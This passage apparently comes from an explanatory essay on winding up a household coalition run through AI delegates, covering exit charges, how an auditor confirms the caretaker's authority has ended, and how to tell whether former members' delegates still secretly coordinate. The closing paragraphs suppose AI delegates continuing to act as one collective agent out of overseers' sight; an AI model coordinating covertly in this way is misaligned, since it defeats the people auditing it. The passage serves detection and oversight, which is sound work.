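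Charging leavers also has a drawback, since the coalition could discourage members from leaving by signing contracts that are expensive to end. The cap on surviving debts limits this. The charge should also not exceed the loss the departures cause. If 400 households leave and 80 new ones take over part of their demand, the supplier charges for 320 households, a total of 38,400 dollars. Each leaver then pays 96 dollars and gets back 404.

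### How an outsider could confirm that the coalition has stopped

A former member or a regulator shouldn't have to rely on the caretaker's word. Starting from the list made on day −90, the auditor can ask every bank, supplier and model company to sign a statement that it refuses orders under the old authority and lists those it had already accepted. If one supplier doesn't answer, the verdict under Zhu and Wang's scheme is indeterminate, even on day 90. The caretaker's powers still end that day, but the trustee holds the money for that supplier.

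With the services' permission, the auditor can also test the old credentials by using them to send each service a one-dollar order, which the service should refuse. The bank statements should show payments only for tasks on the closed list. These checks would catch some false statements, but not a payment account missing from the original list.

Former members' delegates may also keep acting as one collective agent without any shared credential or money, so the auditor would have to look at what they do. Suppose 700 of the 1,000 former members use the same electricity supplier on day 90. If 680 of 1,000 similar households that never joined also use it, and their delegates run on the same models, the likely explanation is a good price or models that choose alike. If only 300 of the comparison households use it, the former members may still be coordinating, or they may have stayed with a company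 they knew. It would be more suspicious if all 700 switched to another supplier in the same week while the comparison households switched at different times.
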